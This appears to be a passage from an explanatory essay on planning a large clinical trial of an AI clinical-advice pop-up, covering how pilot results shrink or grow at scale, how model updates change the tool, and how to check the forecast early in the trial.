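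A pilot is more useful for estimating the other inputs. It can show how often doctors order tests without the tool, how many patients are eligible each week, and how many of them the researchers lose track of. The correlation among one doctor's decisions is difficult to estimate from ten or twenty doctors, so the clinic should calculate the trial's size for several plausible values. The pilot's interval can also show whether the smallest improvement worth having is plausible with the pop-up.

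### What changes at scale

A precise pilot can still mispredict the large trial's result if conditions change afterwards. A new alert gets attention that may fade with use. The practices that volunteer for a pilot often have keen managers and reliable computers. The design team visits them, answers questions and repairs faults within days, but cannot do this for a hundred practices.

Modest losses in the pop-up's effect compound between the pilot and the large trial. Suppose the pop-up keeps 80% of its effect once the novelty has gone, 80% of what remains in ordinary practices, and 70% of that without coaching. The number of extra tests per 100 flagged patients would fall from 25 to about 11, and the trial would need about 28,400 patients per group instead of 5,300. The clinic can measure some of these losses in the pilot by including a few reluctant practices, withdrawing the coaching from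 a random half of the sites, and continuing until the take rate settles.

Effects can also grow. Sankar and colleagues suggest that contrail avoidance may work better once every plan accounts for contrails, because dispatchers will no longer have to choose between two kinds of plan. Penda already had regular audits and feedback on performance, and Agweyu and colleagues think AI Consult might achieve more in clinics that start from a lower standard. But such clinics may also lack the fast connection and computerised records that the tool needs, so someone would have to test it there.

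Model updates change the tool being tested. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a benchmark for its time, since newer models are likely to reason better. Better advice could raise both terms in the dilution formula, by making each followed suggestion more useful and by giving clinicians more reason to trust the advice. However, the physicians already approved of most of the red alerts, and the rate of full adherence was low, so there was probably more room to improve adherence than to improve the advice. A newer model might also notice problems that GPT-4o missed, and a review of alerts would not reveal those problems.

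Even identifying the model version can be difficult. The trial's report lists the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so either the clinicians started with another version or the date is wrong. If an update changes many of the alerts on a fixed set of past visits, the clinic should repeat the silent running and a short live pilot before giving every doctor the new version.

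The clinic can also check the forecast early in the trial. After the first 500 flagged patients in each group, an independent statistician could compare how many tests doctors have ordered, without looking at complications. If the pop-up is adding 11 tests per 100 patients instead of the forecast 25, the clinic can enlarge the trial or stop it before spending years on a result it could not interpret.
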